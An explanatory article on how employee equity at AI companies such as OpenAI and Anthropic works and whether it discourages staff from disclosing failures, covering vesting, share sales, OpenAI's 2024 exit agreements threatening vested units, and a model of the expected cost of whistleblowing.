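# Employee equity at AI companies and the disclosure of failures

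## How AI companies pay staff in shares

Employee equity is pay in the form of an ownership share in the company, or a contractual right whose value follows the company's value. Start-ups have long used it to hire people they could not afford on salary alone. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both pay this way, and their rapid growth has made many employees rich on paper and some rich in cash.

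Employees who hold shares are often the first to know when something goes wrong, such as when a model fails a safety test or the company quietly drops a public commitment. They can raise the failure with managers, the board or a regulator, or publicise it by going to the press or the public. Either step could cost them money if the company punishes them or the shares fall, so critics argue that equity discourages staff from speaking up. Others think that owners have good reason to speak up, since a hidden failure can ruin what they own. Still others think the shares matter less than the contract terms that come with them. Judging these views requires knowing what staff hold, when it becomes theirs and when they can sell it.

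### Options, stock units and profit units

An option is a right to buy a share at a price, called the exercise price, that the company fixes on the day of the grant. If the share price later rises above the exercise price, the holder can buy the share for less than it is worth. If it falls below, the holder lets the option lapse. Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91 when the company went public at $83 a share in November 2026, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). The average option was therefore worth about $80.

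The average option's exercise price is $2.91, so far below the $83 share price that the option behaves much like a share. If the share price halved to $41.50, the gain on the average option would fall by 52 per cent, from $80.09 to $38.59. A hypothetical recruit with an exercise price of $83 would gain nothing by exercising unless the share price rose above $83.

A restricted stock unit is a promise to hand over a share once the holder has met certain conditions, usually a period of service. The holder pays no exercise price, so the unit keeps some value for as long as the share does. Companies tend to move from options to stock units as they grow, because a high exercise price leaves new recruits little room for profit. Private companies often also require a stock market listing or a sale of the company before they deliver the share, so an employee can complete the required service and still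 own no shares.

Under its earlier structure, in which a non-profit controlled a business that capped its investors' returns, OpenAI gave staff a less common instrument called profit participation units. These were contractual claims on the business's future profits. OpenAI was making losses and had no profits to share, so a unit's value depended on what investors would pay for it in sales that OpenAI organised, and that price rose with the company's valuation. These are the "units" mentioned in the exit papers that caused a scandal in 2024. OpenAI replaced them with ordinary shares in October 2025, when it reorganised as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.

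### One grant, month by month

Vesting is the schedule by which granted equity becomes the employee's own. Suppose an engineer joins a private AI company and receives 48,000 options with an exercise price of $5. Under the usual terms for an American start-up, no options vest during the first year, 12,000 vest on the first anniversary (the "cliff"), and 1,000 vest each month for the next three years.

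An engineer might receive 48,000 options that vest over four years, each with an exercise price of $5. An engineer who leaves after eleven months gets nothing. At twelve months, 12,000 options vest, and another 1,000 vest each month after that. If the engineer resigns at the end of month 30, 30,000 options have vested and the remaining 18,000 go back to the company. If investors in the latest funding round paid $45 a share, each vested option has a paper gain of $40.

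Employees who leave must pay to exercise their vested options, and many grants give them only 90 days to do it, though some companies allow years. Those without the cash can lose options that vested years ago. The engineer must pay $150,000 for 30,000 shares worth $1.35 million, and may owe tax on the $1.2 million difference before selling any of them. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, describes this problem as a common frustration at companies that stay private for a long time.

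Suppose the company organises a sale a year later, still at $45 a share, and lets former staff sell a fifth of their shares. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that Anthropic set the same fraction in its first buyback, with a cap of $2 million a person. The engineer sells 6,000 shares for $270,000, and the original grant is now split three ways.

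| Part of the grant | Options | Paper gain at $45 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested at resignation | 18,000 | $720,000 | Lost |
| Vested and sold | 6,000 | $240,000 | Cash, before tax |
| Vested and unsold | 24,000 | $960,000 | Kept, with no way to sell until the company holds another sale or lists |

### What the company can still do to the holder

A company has almost complete power over unvested equity because it can take the equity away by ending the job, without any unusual contract term. Most American employees work "at will", so their employer may dismiss them for almost any reason, although several laws protect some kinds of whistleblowing. If the company had fired the engineer in month 30, the engineer would have lost the same 18,000 options. A company can also keep a troublesome employee but withhold the new grants that colleagues receive.

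Employees who are dismissed ordinarily keep vested equity that they cannot sell. But the company decides whether to hold a sale, who may take part and how much each person may sell, so a former employee who is out of favour could own shares worth millions of dollars and be unable to sell any of them. Depending on the wording of documents the employee may have signed years earlier, the company may also have a right to buy the shares back or even cancel them. OpenAI threatened this kind of equity in its exit papers.

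Once shareholders can sell freely, the company has much less to threaten them with. A shareholder in a listed company can sell through a broker without the company's permission. Current staff still face some restrictions. Companies commonly bar them from trading in the weeks before financial results, and insider trading law forbids them to sell on important information that the public lacks. An employee who has discovered a serious, unannounced failure may therefore be barred from selling. After a sale, the company would generally have to go to court to recover the proceeds.

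Separately, a fall in the share price makes every holder poorer, whether or not their shares have vested, without any manager deciding to punish anyone. An employee with nothing to fear from the company could still lose a large sum when bad news comes out.

### Why staff need permission to sell

Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company's main class of stock had never had a public market, even though Anthropic was by then one of the most valuable companies in the world. A willing buyer may still exist, but the usual obstacle to a sale is the award agreement or the company's bylaws, which forbid a transfer without the company's consent or give the company the first right to buy.

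Companies want such terms partly so that they can choose their owners and partly because of American securities law. The law restricts the resale of shares that the company has not registered with the regulator, and it can require a private company with too many shareholders to publish its accounts. Outsiders who buy anyway take a risk, because private deals can come with restrictions and doubts about who owns the shares, according to the personal-finance site SmartAsset.

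Before a company lists on a stock exchange, staff usually sell their shares through a tender offer, in which the company or investors it chooses buy them at a set price. OpenAI had completed at least eight such sales in five years by June 2026, Wilson reports. A listing gives staff a larger opportunity to sell because the public can buy the shares. A lock-up normally stops existing holders from selling for some months after the listing, so that a rush of shares does not drive down the price. Anthropic's lock-up was looser than most at the start and let non-founder staff sell up to a tenth of their stock on the first day of trading, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*.

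### How much staff hold

Anthropic's listing produced the first detailed public count of the equity held by staff at a leading AI company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the final prospectus listed 1,774,342,693 shares under option and 1,026,660,010 restricted stock units. At the IPO price of $83 each, they come to about $232.5 billion, or a mean of $43.9 million for each of some 5,300 employees.

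That total excludes the seven co-founders. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, gives the $44 million as the average for non-founder staff and puts the combined wealth of staff and founders at roughly $433 billion when the shares closed at $97.17. Headlines that credited "staff" with $430 billion included the founders. The options and stock units alone were worth about $272 billion at that price, which leaves about $23 billion for each founder. This is consistent with estimates of about $20 billion each at the listing price.

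The mean, though, is a poor guide to what an ordinary employee has. Hill, a firm that tracks shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and 600 more than $100 million (Firoz, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires*). The employee in the middle of the ranking, at about number 2,650, would be just inside the group above $10 million, so the median is probably a little over $10 million, roughly a quarter of the mean. The 2,500 people below $10 million could together hold at most about $23 billion, a tenth of the pool. Hill's figures are estimates from a model, and the prospectus gives no breakdown to check them against.

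All the stock units still had a service condition to meet on 19 November 2026, EconoTimes notes, so staff had yet to earn about $85 billion of the $232.5 billion pool. The total does not deduct tax or the roughly $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options. It also leaves out shares that employees already owned outright, which would increase it.

The difference between the rich and the very rich at Anthropic is mostly when they were hired. Firoz quotes Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, as saying that "being early is more important, in terms of a financial outcome, than being senior." Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of the present staff have served less than two years. If their grants follow the usual four-year schedule, most of what they received on joining is still unvested. Recent recruits therefore stand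 to lose a larger part of their stake if they are dismissed, while early employees, whose holdings are much bigger and mostly vested, have more money exposed to changes in the share price.

There is no equivalent count for OpenAI, which has filed to list only confidentially and so has no public prospectus. The closest per-head figure comes from the accounts of its British subsidiary, whose 110 staff cost an average of about £2.3 million each in 2025 (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Share awards made up £168 million of the total and salaries £87 million, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*. That is about £1.5 million in shares per person, but it covers one year's pay at one office and cannot be compared with Anthropic's $44 million, which is an accumulated holding.

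Past share sales give a rough minimum for the wealth of OpenAI's longer-serving people. About 600 of them sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of $11 million each, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (36氪, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. *OpenAI выкупила у сотрудников акции почти на $7 млрд* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that OpenAI bought almost $7 billion more from current and former staff in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. These sums leave out any shares the sellers kept, which may be worth a great deal, since about 75 of those who sold in October 2025 reached the limit of $30 million per person.

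## OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Vested equity normally stays with the employee who earned it. In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had been telling people who resigned that they could lose theirs unless they signed an agreement that included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI apologised within days and dropped the non-criticism requirement. It maintains that it never took vested equity from anyone.

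The story broke in the same week that the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who was also a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike both left on 14 May. Their team had worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever wrote a warm farewell message, but Leike wrote only "I resigned", and outsiders spent several days guessing why he had left.

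On 17 May, Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI's exit agreement banned former staff from criticising the company for life. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Piper's second report, in Vox on 22 May, added copies of the documents.

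### How OpenAI could cancel vested units

OpenAI kept its staff's profit participation units in a holding company called Aestas, LLC. Staff held them through a second company, Aestas Management Company, but the same rules applied. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which took effect on 10 April 2023, sets out those rules. Units vested on the usual four-year schedule.

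A departing holder could still lose vested units. The holder had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, which is a promise not to sue over anything that happened up to the day of departure. If the holder didn't sign, the units "shall be cancelled and reduced to zero", effective from the departure date. The holder would also have to return any profits the company had paid out on the units since that date.

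The cancellation clause required a release of claims and did not mention criticism of the company. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI wrote it, so OpenAI could add other promises and treat a refusal to make them as a refusal to sign. The clause protected a few of the leaver's rights, such as the right to sue over things the company did later. A lawyer could have argued that a duty to sign a release did not include a duty to stay silent for life, but the leaver would have had to risk losing the units to test that argument.

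A recruit who read the clause when joining would probably have expected to sign an ordinary waiver when leaving. The extra terms came at departure, after the employee had earned the units.

### The letter and the release

When someone resigned, OpenAI sent a letter confirming the end of the job. The version in use in 2024 declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member" as of the last day of work, which started the 60-day period. It told anyone with vested units that, to keep them, they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" (OpenAI, 2024). Neither the letter nor the clause behind it mentioned criticism.

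The promise of silence was in the General Release itself, a contract of 25 numbered paragraphs. Companies often pay severance in return for a release, so an employee who refuses to sign forgoes extra money. OpenAI offered no extra money. An employee who signed would "retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date", which the employee had already earned.

The non-disparagement paragraph barred the employee from making disparaging or derogatory statements to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI’s reputation". It covered statements about the company and its directors, officers, investors and affiliates. It had no end date and no exception for true statements. An employee who gave a reporter an accurate account of a failed safety test could well have broken it.

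A separate paragraph required the employee to keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever". The employee could show them to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, but was liable if any of those people disclosed them. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a violation. The wording is slightly narrower because it covers the terms, so an employee might have been able to admit to signing something. But the promise not to criticise was one of the terms, so a former employee who kept quiet because of the contract could not give that as the reason.

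Former employees who signed could still lose their units. If OpenAI proved that they had broken the non-disparagement or confidentiality terms, it was entitled to recover the equity and its legal costs. An employee who signed in 2024 would still have risked the units by criticising OpenAI ten years later. Disputes went to an arbitrator in San Francisco, and both sides gave up the right to a judge or jury.

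The contract restricted employees much less in reporting a failure to a regulator than in publicising it. Under the release, they could still file charges with federal or state agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations. They also kept any labour rights that the law does not let people sign away. But they gave up any money that an agency might recover for them, as well as claims they already had for retaliation and under whistleblowing laws.

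### Seven days to sign

The holding company's rules gave departing employees 60 days to provide a release, but the release OpenAI offered became void if the employee did not sign it within seven days. An employee who missed that deadline might still have had 53 days to satisfy the rules, but only with a release that OpenAI accepted, and OpenAI had no obligation to offer another.

Vox found two cases in which OpenAI sent documents with the seven-day limit. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a representative replied that the release required a signature within seven days. A second employee asked for two more weeks. OpenAI replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", and that it was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

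Most former employees gave in, according to Vox. One held out and hired a lawyer. In later documents, OpenAI no longer threatened to cancel his units but warned him that if he did not sign, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or any other sale the company organised.

The holding company's rules supported the warning, because they let Aestas's managing company, which OpenAI controlled, choose who could take part in a sale. If excluded, the former employee would have kept his units but had no practical way to sell them, and OpenAI could truthfully have said that it had not cancelled anything.

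When Vox asked about this tactic, a spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change. The spokesperson did not say whether the company could exclude someone from sales for refusing to sign. Vox could not establish who had authorised the warning.

OpenAI's 2023 agreement also let it buy out a former employee at any time at what the agreement called fair market value, which would end the holder's share in any later growth. OpenAI could also cancel the units of members whom it removed on certain grounds. Dismissal alone was not enough, although Vox described this power as covering any employee whom OpenAI dismissed. But one of the grounds was a good-faith judgement by OpenAI that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, and a company could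 fairly easily reach that judgement about a prominent critic.

### Who signed, and what Altman knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X on 18 May. He acknowledged "a provision about potential equity cancellation" in the company's previous exit documents, said OpenAI had never used it, and apologised. He wrote that this was one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

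Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in an internal message leaked to Vox that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for how long it had lasted.

Four days after Altman's apology, Vox published papers with the executives' names on them.

| Document | Date | Who signed for OpenAI | Effect on vested units |
|---|---|---|---|
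| Aestas holding-company agreement | 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Cancelled them if the holder did not sign a release within 60 days, and let OpenAI choose who could sell |
| Letter confirming a resignation | 2024 | Diane Yoon, vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel | Told the leaver to sign a release within 60 days to keep them |
| General Release | 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | Let the leaver keep them in return for silence, and let OpenAI recover them after a breach |

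Altman signed the 2023 agreement three times, once for the company that managed Aestas and twice on behalf of its members, under a power of attorney. The cancellation clause had been in force over his signature for 13 months when he wrote that he had not known. His apology also attributed the problem to the "exit docs", but the power to cancel came from the holding company's founding rules.

Altman's signatures do not prove that he had read the clause, which is on page 51 of a long legal document, since chief executives sign many papers that lawyers have prepared and summarised for them. The signatures also do not show that he knew how OpenAI was using the clause. It requires only a release of claims, so he could have known about it without knowing that his staff had added a promise of silence to the release and were giving people a week to sign. "This" in his apology could refer to the provision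 or to the practice, and the signed papers are much better evidence that he knew about the provision than that he knew about the practice.

Many people drew a harsher conclusion. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know about the clauses, and Business Insider's *Silicon Valley doesn't seem to be buying Sam Altman's NDA pleas* (2024) described scepticism in the industry. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised without answering the question.

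It is harder to believe that the executives who handled departures were unaware of the provision. The resignation letter is short, and the condition on vested units appears in one plain sentence above Yoon's and Kwon's names. When Kwon wrote that the team had "caught" the provision in the spring of 2024, he may have meant that someone had finally recognised it as a problem, but he can hardly have meant that nobody at OpenAI knew it existed.

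### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned because he lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work). He refused to sign the exit papers. His decision became widely known through a thread on the forum LessWrong, in which the user simeon_c suggested that donors reimburse him, partly to encourage others to refuse.

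Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in future, though he did not yet know what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. He was also unsure whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

Others in the thread argued about that last point. One asked whether Kokotajlo's freedom to speak could do more good than the money would have done if he had signed and given it away. Another answered that a secret promise not to criticise a leading AI company should disqualify a person from leading work on AI safety, especially in policy, and that Kokotajlo had a good chance of doing such work. A third commenter reasonably but wrongly assumed that he meant unvested equity, since companies do not usually make people sign anything to keep what has vested.

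By his own account, Kokotajlo believed he had given the money up. The holding company's rules supported that belief, because they cancelled a person's units automatically if that person missed the 60-day deadline. OpenAI later said it had not cancelled anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. If so, it had not applied the clause to the people who refused, and Kokotajlo still owned his units. In the same thread, simeon_c later wrote that Piper's reporting had pushed OpenAI to give them back, a second-hand account that is consistent with what OpenAI told all its former staff.

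Either way, he did not know the outcome when he decided. He gave up what he believed was most of his family's wealth to remain free to make criticisms he had not yet formulated. Few people would do that, so a company relying on such a threat would have little reason to worry about the exceptions.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI first responded on the night Piper's report came out, saying that it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

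Altman went a little further in a post the next day. He wrote that the team had already been fixing the exit paperwork for about a month, and he invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him. Each of them therefore had to ask the chief executive for a release.

Staff questioned Altman, Kwon and Lightcap about the agreements at a company meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Three months earlier, an employee share sale had valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which meant many of the staff present had a lot of money at stake.

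OpenAI fully reversed its position in a memo to former employees on 23 May, which CNBC (2024) obtained. It acknowledged that it might have told departing employees they had to sign a release with a non-disparagement provision to keep their vested units. It said that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms or the terms against recruiting its staff. In an accompanying statement, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It also said it was "incredibly sorry" for not changing the language sooner.

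OpenAI did not release former employees whose non-disparagement provisions were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Because of that exception, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" of past employees were released. OpenAI did not name those still bound. They had presumably negotiated their own terms, since the provision in the standard exit agreement was one-sided, and people who negotiated their own terms are more likely to have been senior.

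The memo helped former staff much more than Altman's offer to hear from them individually, because it reached people without their having to ask and gave them a written assurance that the company would find difficult to go back on. Neither of Piper's reports contradicts the central claim that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity. Her reports and the memo were about what OpenAI had told people it could do.

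### How an unused threat keeps people quiet

A person deciding whether to speak has to consider what the company might do. Suppose a departing employee has $2 million in vested units and $350,000 in other assets, so that the units make up 85 per cent of the total, as in Kokotajlo's estimate. If the employee thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the company would cancel the units in response to public criticism, the expected loss from speaking is $200,000.

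Most people would give up more than the expected loss to avoid that gamble, because in the bad case they lose most of their wealth. Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person. On that assumption, the gamble is worth as much to the leaver as a guaranteed $1.94 million or so (2.35^0.9 × 0.35^0.1, in millions of dollars). The leaver would give up about $407,000 of the $2.35 million to avoid the risk. If the chance of loss were only one in a hundred, the figure would still be about $44,000. A former employee who criticises the company in public usually earns nothing by it, and most of any benefit goes to other people.

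The secrecy clause made the risk harder to judge. Former employees who had signed could not compare terms with one another, and new leavers had little way to learn whether OpenAI had ever taken action against anyone. The company had emailed these new leavers a warning about their equity, and they had a week to find a lawyer.

OpenAI's record of never cancelling units is therefore weak evidence that the threat was harmless. A company would have the same record if it never meant to use the clause or if nearly all its departing employees signed the agreement and kept to it.

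It is unclear how much criticism the agreements prevented. Piper attributed the silence of former staff to them, and they probably explain some of it. But many people who leave a company have no wish to criticise it, and others stay quiet for the sake of friends, references or their next job. Leike, however, wrote publicly three days after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI, when the 60 days in the standard papers had barely begun.

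### What the reversal left in place

Former staff still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the exit papers, but he wrote in the LessWrong thread that he was "still under confidentiality obligations" from a document he signed when he joined. The General Release had also left earlier confidentiality agreements in force. A former employee could now call OpenAI reckless, but might still be unable to disclose the test result or internal message that would persuade others.

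In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped to organise an open letter from current and former AI company staff. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the letter gave few specifics. His one concrete complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer thought the agreements that staff had signed as a condition of their jobs might explain why the charges had so little detail. The signatories may also have had few specific failures to report.

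The May statements did not cover share sales either. Vox noted that OpenAI had not committed to letting people sell regardless of what they had signed or said. The following month, OpenAI gave up forced buyouts and, as Newsio (2024) reported, opened its share sales to former staff who had joined competitors, whom it had previously excluded. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's assurance in May that where former employees worked had made no difference.

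OpenAI also kept its general control over who may buy and sell its equity. On a page about unauthorised transactions, it warns that sales in breach of its transfer restrictions "may result in the invalidation of the underlying equity". The warning is unrelated to criticism of the company, but a holder who cannot sell through OpenAI and breaches the restrictions by selling to someone else could still end up with nothing.

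The reversal also could not change the size of an employee's stake. In July 2026, Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity, which he could not yet sell, was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was "stressing about what's going to happen to it". He was speaking openly then about weaknesses in the AI labs' business. He suspected that most of his former colleagues did not think much about their equity.

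## The view that a stake in the company keeps staff quiet

OpenAI's 2024 exit documents put at risk equity that people had already earned. Critics of equity pay think a company can keep staff quiet without such documents. They argue that an employee whose savings depend on the share price already has a reason to keep bad news private, and that managers have less visible ways to punish someone who publicises it.

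*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that, among American companies accused of false accounting, those that granted more stock options to ordinary staff were less likely to face whistleblowing allegations. One of the three researchers explained the result in a newspaper interview that Posner (2016) quotes: "Companies compensate you for not speaking up." Rajgopal said in Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School* (2016) that even a slight rise in stock incentives can make employees less likely to report wrongdoing. The researchers called their evidence "circumstantial" because they could not observe why anyone had stayed quiet.

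Some former AI company staff describe the same pressure. William Saunders, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in February 2024, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Though OpenAI had since told him that it did not intend to enforce it, he told TIME that by giving an interview he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars". Excluding him from OpenAI's share sales would have been enough to block that access. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), which implies that the colleagues he left behind still gain from a higher valuation.

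*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that Kokotajlo helped organise in June 2024, asked companies not to retaliate against critics "by hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would cover exclusion from a share sale as well as cancellation of vested equity.

### The premises

Put as an argument, the view has four premises:

1. When a serious failure becomes public, the company's shares lose value.
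2. Staff know this.
3. Much of their wealth is in those shares.
4. The company can punish the person who spoke, partly through that person's equity.

It follows that an employee who publicises a failure should expect to lose money, possibly a lot, and that some people who would otherwise speak will stay quiet. Call and colleagues claim only that money matters "on the margin", that is, for people who could go either way, so the argument doesn't require anyone to be greedy.

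In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes describes how the first premise might work. As AI models take more actions on users' behalf, a failure can do more damage, and investors may lose money through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower launches or the lost trust of business customers. Any of these would reduce the profits investors expect. A private company has no daily share price, so its staff would see the loss at the next funding round or tender offer. In practice, though, shares may hardly fall in value after news of many failures.

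The second premise is easy to grant, and Anthropic seems to worry about it. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that one candidate recalled being asked in the company's culture interview how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Another candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had admitted they "would not be happy", and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Fore's *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried about whether large financial incentives make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission. The interview question probably screens out few people, because some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching and anyone can easily claim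 they would be happy to see the shares go to zero.

Anthropic's prospectus and Kokotajlo's estimate of his own finances support the third premise well, at least for many staff. The fourth is harder to measure. AIWI, a group that supports people who report problems at AI companies, has collected six cases of named technology whistleblowers and sixteen anonymous ones. Lukasz Krupski reported safety concerns at Tesla, which put him under surveillance and sanctioned him. AIWI reports that he won two legal cases and about £10,000 but is still out of work. But another of the six still works for the company where they raised concerns. AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70, so they show that punishment happens but not how often.

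Anonymity makes punishment less likely, but it can fail. According to AIWI, it emerged in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare news stories based on leaks with internal records and work out which employees had seen the information.

### The expected cost of speaking

The premises can be turned into a rough sum. The expected cost to an employee of publicising a failure is

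(1 − q)·d·(V + U) + p·U + x·k·V

The figures below are invented, for an employee of a private AI company.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the employee's vested equity | $4 million |
| U | Value of the employee's unvested equity | $3 million |
| d | Fraction by which the news lowers the value of the shares | 3% |
| q | Chance that the news would come out anyway | 0.5 |
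| p | Chance that the company dismisses the employee for speaking | 0.3 |
| x | Chance that the company excludes the employee from share sales | 0.2 |
| k | Fraction of the vested equity's value lost through exclusion | 0.25 |

The term (1 − q)·d·(V + U) is the employee's share of the damage to the company. Speaking causes this loss only if the news would otherwise have stayed secret, which has probability 1 − q. Here the term is 0.5 × 0.03 × $7 million, or $105,000.

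Dismissal costs the employee all the unvested equity, so p·U is 0.3 × $3 million, or $900,000. Exclusion from sales costs less because the employee keeps the shares and may be able to sell them after a listing. With k at 0.25, x·k·V is 0.2 × 0.25 × $4 million, or $200,000. The total is $1,205,000.

The formula does not account for small overlaps between the terms. For example, an employee who has lost the unvested equity through dismissal cannot also lose 3 per cent of it if the price falls. Correcting for the overlaps would reduce the total by about $16,500.

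Suppose the employee has also signed terms like those in OpenAI's 2024 documents and sees a 50 per cent chance that the company will cancel the vested equity. That adds $2 million to the expected loss from disclosure. Or suppose the failure is serious enough to cut the value of the shares by 30 per cent.

| Source of loss | 3% fall | 30% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the value of the shares | $105,000 | $1,050,000 |
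| Dismissal | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Exclusion from sales | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $1,205,000 | $2,150,000 |
| Total with a 50% chance of cancellation | $3,205,000 | $4,150,000 |

For modest falls in the share price, the company's power over the equity outweighs the employee's stake in its reputation. With a 3 per cent fall, the company's power to dismiss and exclude accounts for more than nine-tenths of the cost to the employee in the basic case. The price would have to fall by about 31 per cent for the damage to the shares to cost the employee as much as that power does, or by about 89 per cent if the risk of cancellation is included.

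That conclusion does not depend on the rather high figure for dismissal. Even if the company never excluded anyone from a sale, a 3.5 per cent chance of dismissal would cost this employee as much as the 3 per cent price fall. Anthropic's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading towards $1 trillion by 28 November, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. After a fall that large, staff would hardly notice another 3 per cent.

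The expected cost depends a good deal on the speaker's position. A former employee with the same $4 million of vested shares has no job or unvested equity to lose, so the expected cost drops to $260,000. This may partly explain why so many public critics of AI companies are former employees. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the June 2024 letter did so anonymously, although two former employees did as well.

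Raising a failure inside the company also costs an employee much less than publicising it. The share price does not move while the news stays inside the company, and a manager has less reason to retaliate. If the chance of dismissal were one in twenty and there were no risk of exclusion, the expected cost would be $150,000. The argument that equity keeps staff quiet is therefore much weaker for internal reports. However, an employee who has complained internally becomes an obvious suspect if the same story later appears in the press.

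If twenty people know about a failed test, one of them will probably talk, so q, the chance that the news comes out anyway, is high. Each of them then has less to lose by talking, but also a reason to leave it to somebody else.

The calculation also leaves out any reward for speaking. The American securities regulator pays some whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and by 2016 its largest award had passed $30 million, Posner notes. A payment that large would easily cover the losses in the example. But these awards are available only for reporting violations of securities law, and a company can fail a safety test without breaking that law.

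### Colleagues with money at stake

An employee who publicises a failure may make colleagues poorer too. At Anthropic's listing price, a 3 per cent fall would cut the average employee's $44 million stake by about $1.3 million and the staff's combined stake by about $7 billion. Some of those colleagues are the employee's friends, and others will one day be asked for a reference. They can make the employee's life unpleasant even if no manager decides to retaliate, and the formula doesn't account for this.

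Colleagues may disapprove of disclosure for reasons that have nothing to do with money. When the June 2024 letter appeared, Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, criticised it on X. He argued that safety work depends on people trusting one another to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation", TIME reports. His concern was reasonable, because researchers who expect leaks will probably write less down and show drafts to fewer people. But a colleague worried about the next share sale could make the same objection, and the person being criticised would have trouble telling which motive was behind it.

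Dissent is especially visible when most staff act together, because colleagues can easily notice who has not joined in. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, employees signed a letter calling on the board to resign. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed the following year, did not sign. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says he agreed that the board should go but had problems with the details of the letter. It is unclear whether his decision not to sign had anything to do with his dismissal.

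Coxon's resignation is a counterexample of sorts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed his warning and put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, said in a personal capacity that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, and named commercial pressure as one reason they continued. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported both statements before the listing, when a lot of money depended on investor sentiment.

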